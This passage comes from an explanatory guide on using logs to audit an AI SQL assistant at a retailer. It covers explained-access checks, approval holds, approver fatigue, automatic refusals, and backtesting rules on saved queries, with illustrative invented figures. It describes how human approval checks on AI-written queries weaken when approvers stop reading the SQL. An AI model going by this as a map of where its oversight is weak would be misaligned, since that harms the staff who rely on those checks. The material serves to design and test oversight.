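An explained access isn't necessarily proper either. If a nurse opens her former husband's record without a good reason, the access still counts as explained if he has an appointment with a doctor in her group. If she opens it again, the second access counts as explained under the repeat-access template because of the first. The researchers checked for false explanations by adding random invented accesses to the log, but people who snoop don't choose patients at random. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider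 Health Data* (2026), a later review, also criticises early research in this field for the limited context in its logs and its lack of validated measures.

The method suits the retailer's support staff, who work on particular customers' problems. It suits the analyst less well because her job covers the whole customer table, so no ticket or appointment connects her to a particular customer. The saved question is more useful for her queries.

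### Using the log to adjust the approval rules

The log can also show whether the retailer is holding the right queries. Suppose the retailer adds a rule in October that holds any query on a table the user hasn't opened before. These are invented figures for the months before and after:

| Measure | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Queries written | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Held for approval | 200 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
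| Held queries that approvers refused | 20 (10%) | 21 (3.5%) |
| Median time to decide | 4 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Errors in 300 unreviewed queries | 3 | 3 |

The new rule held 400 queries for approval, and approvers refused one. The other 399 may have been harmless, or the approvers may have stopped reading them. To find out, the retailer could have a specialist recheck a random 100 of the 399. If she finds no errors, the error rate among all 399 is probably below 3%, and the retailer can limit the rule to tables with sensitive data. If she finds several, the approvers need fewer requests or better information, and the retailer can plant test queries to check whether a change has helped.

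The retailer should also look more closely at the time to decide. If approvers also spend less time on deletions than they did in September, the new requests are probably taking attention away from the ones that matter. The retailer shouldn't reward approvers for speed, because the easiest way to decide faster is to stop reading the SQL.

Automatic refusals should be counted separately. A sudden rise may come from an attacker making repeated attempts, or from a rule that blocks ordinary work. In the second case, staff may start looking for ways around the assistant, such as borrowing a colleague's database password.

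The errors found in the sample can also point to other fixes. Shetty recommends searching the records for kinds of query that the model repeatedly gets wrong. If all three of October's errors came from using the date a parcel arrived when the analyst meant the date the customer requested the return, the retailer should correct the description of that column. If it only held more queries for approval, approvers would have to keep catching the same mistake.

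Shetty also found that reviewers in his pilot approved queries they had doubts about, partly because rejecting them felt rude. He suggests a button that sends a doubtful query to an expert in the subject. If approvers never use the button in a month with 600 requests, the retailer should ask them why.

Before changing a rule, the retailer can apply the new version to the previous month's saved queries. This shows how many queries the rule would have held and whether it would have caught the known errors. The retailer should then test the rule on another month's queries, because a rule written to catch three particular errors may catch nothing else.
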